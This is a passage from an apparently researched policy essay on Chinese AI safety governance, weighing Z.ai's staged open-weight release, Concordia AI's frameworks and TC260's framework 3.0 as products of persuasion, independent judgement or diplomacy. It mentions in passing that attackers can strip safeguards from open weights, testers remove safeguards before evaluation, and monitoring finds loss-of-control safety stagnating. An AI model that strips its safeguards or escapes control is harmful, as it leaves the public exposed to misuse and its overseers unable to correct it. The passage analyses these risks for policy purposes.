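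Tse and colleagues present this release as a good example of staged access, but their own reasoning makes that doubtful. A staged release of open weights ends with everyone having the model, and after that only the safeguards that survive in the weights still matter. If attackers could bypass those without retraining the model, the two weeks of staged access delayed the risk much more than they reduced it. A delay helps somewhat against hacking, because defenders can use the time to patch flaws, but it hardly helps against biological weapons.

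Z.ai may also have been copying Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview more than following any framework. It acted four months after Anthropic, and before its framework with Concordia existed.

There are few signs of similar restraint elsewhere. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as pressing ahead with cyber abilities while some American ones slow down, though a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* that October says that Kimi, the developer Moonshot's model family, had curbed cyber-offence. The same newsletter summarises Concordia's monitoring of frontier models. In May, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, several models had crossed a key risk threshold. An official at the internet regulator's technical centre told 央广网, in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*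 (2026), that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

### Persuasion, independent judgement or diplomacy

Some of the borrowing is clear. The Shanghai researchers cited Anthropic's policy, the company commitments share wording with those made in Seoul, and the open-weight framework cites the EU code, Britain's testing institute and papers co-written by Heim and Anderljung. Much of the borrowed material, such as instructions for removing a model's safeguards before testing it, is also too technical to be of much use to a government that only wants to sound responsible abroad.

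But most of this detail comes from a small group of people. Concordia co-wrote the open-weight framework and both versions of the Shanghai framework, and its staff already shared many of the originators' concerns. The red lines, and the consequences attached to them, appear in these documents but not in the commitments that 17 companies signed. The arguments clearly persuaded some Chinese researchers and probably influenced one company, but it is much less clear that they persuaded ministries.

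Officials had their own reasons to care about AI safety. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national priorities, called for systems to oversee AI safety and grouped the subject with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024 in *AI Safety in China*. The plenum came before any of the documents above but after China had signed the Bletchley declaration, so foreign debate may have influenced even this decision.

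Chinese officials may also mean something different by the same words. President Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant models with goals of their own. He did distinguish "inherent" from "secondary" risks, two of the three categories in TC260's framework, which suggests that the committee's terms had reached the top of the party or that the same people drafted the speech and the framework. In August, the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* still found that regulators were concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content, and that laboratories generally treated safety as compliance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but ranked it a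 medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

The evidence for the diplomatic explanation is mainly timing. Singer says China tends to launch a domestic initiative in its own political language shortly before joining an international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the company commitments came two months before the Paris summit. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework also came out shortly before Xi met President Trump, but this is weak evidence because the launch fit an annual schedule. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) places it at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, a yearly event where TC260 also launched the first version.

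These explanations can all be partly true, and the documents are not enough to distinguish between them. A citation shows that someone read a paper, and identical wording shows that someone had the other text, but neither shows why an official approved the result. Version 3.0 is especially hard to interpret because it followed the summer's break-ins, and people who had never read Shevlane or Anderljung could have drawn the same conclusions from the news.

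The 16 proposed standards may be more revealing because they would have to set requirements for companies. If one of them requires developers to withhold the weights of models above a stated capability, Chinese officials will have accepted a limit that their own companies declined to include in 2024, even though it would somewhat weaken an open-weight strategy the government has supported. Standards that cover only documentation and illegal content would suggest that the red lines are still held mostly by Concordia and its partners.
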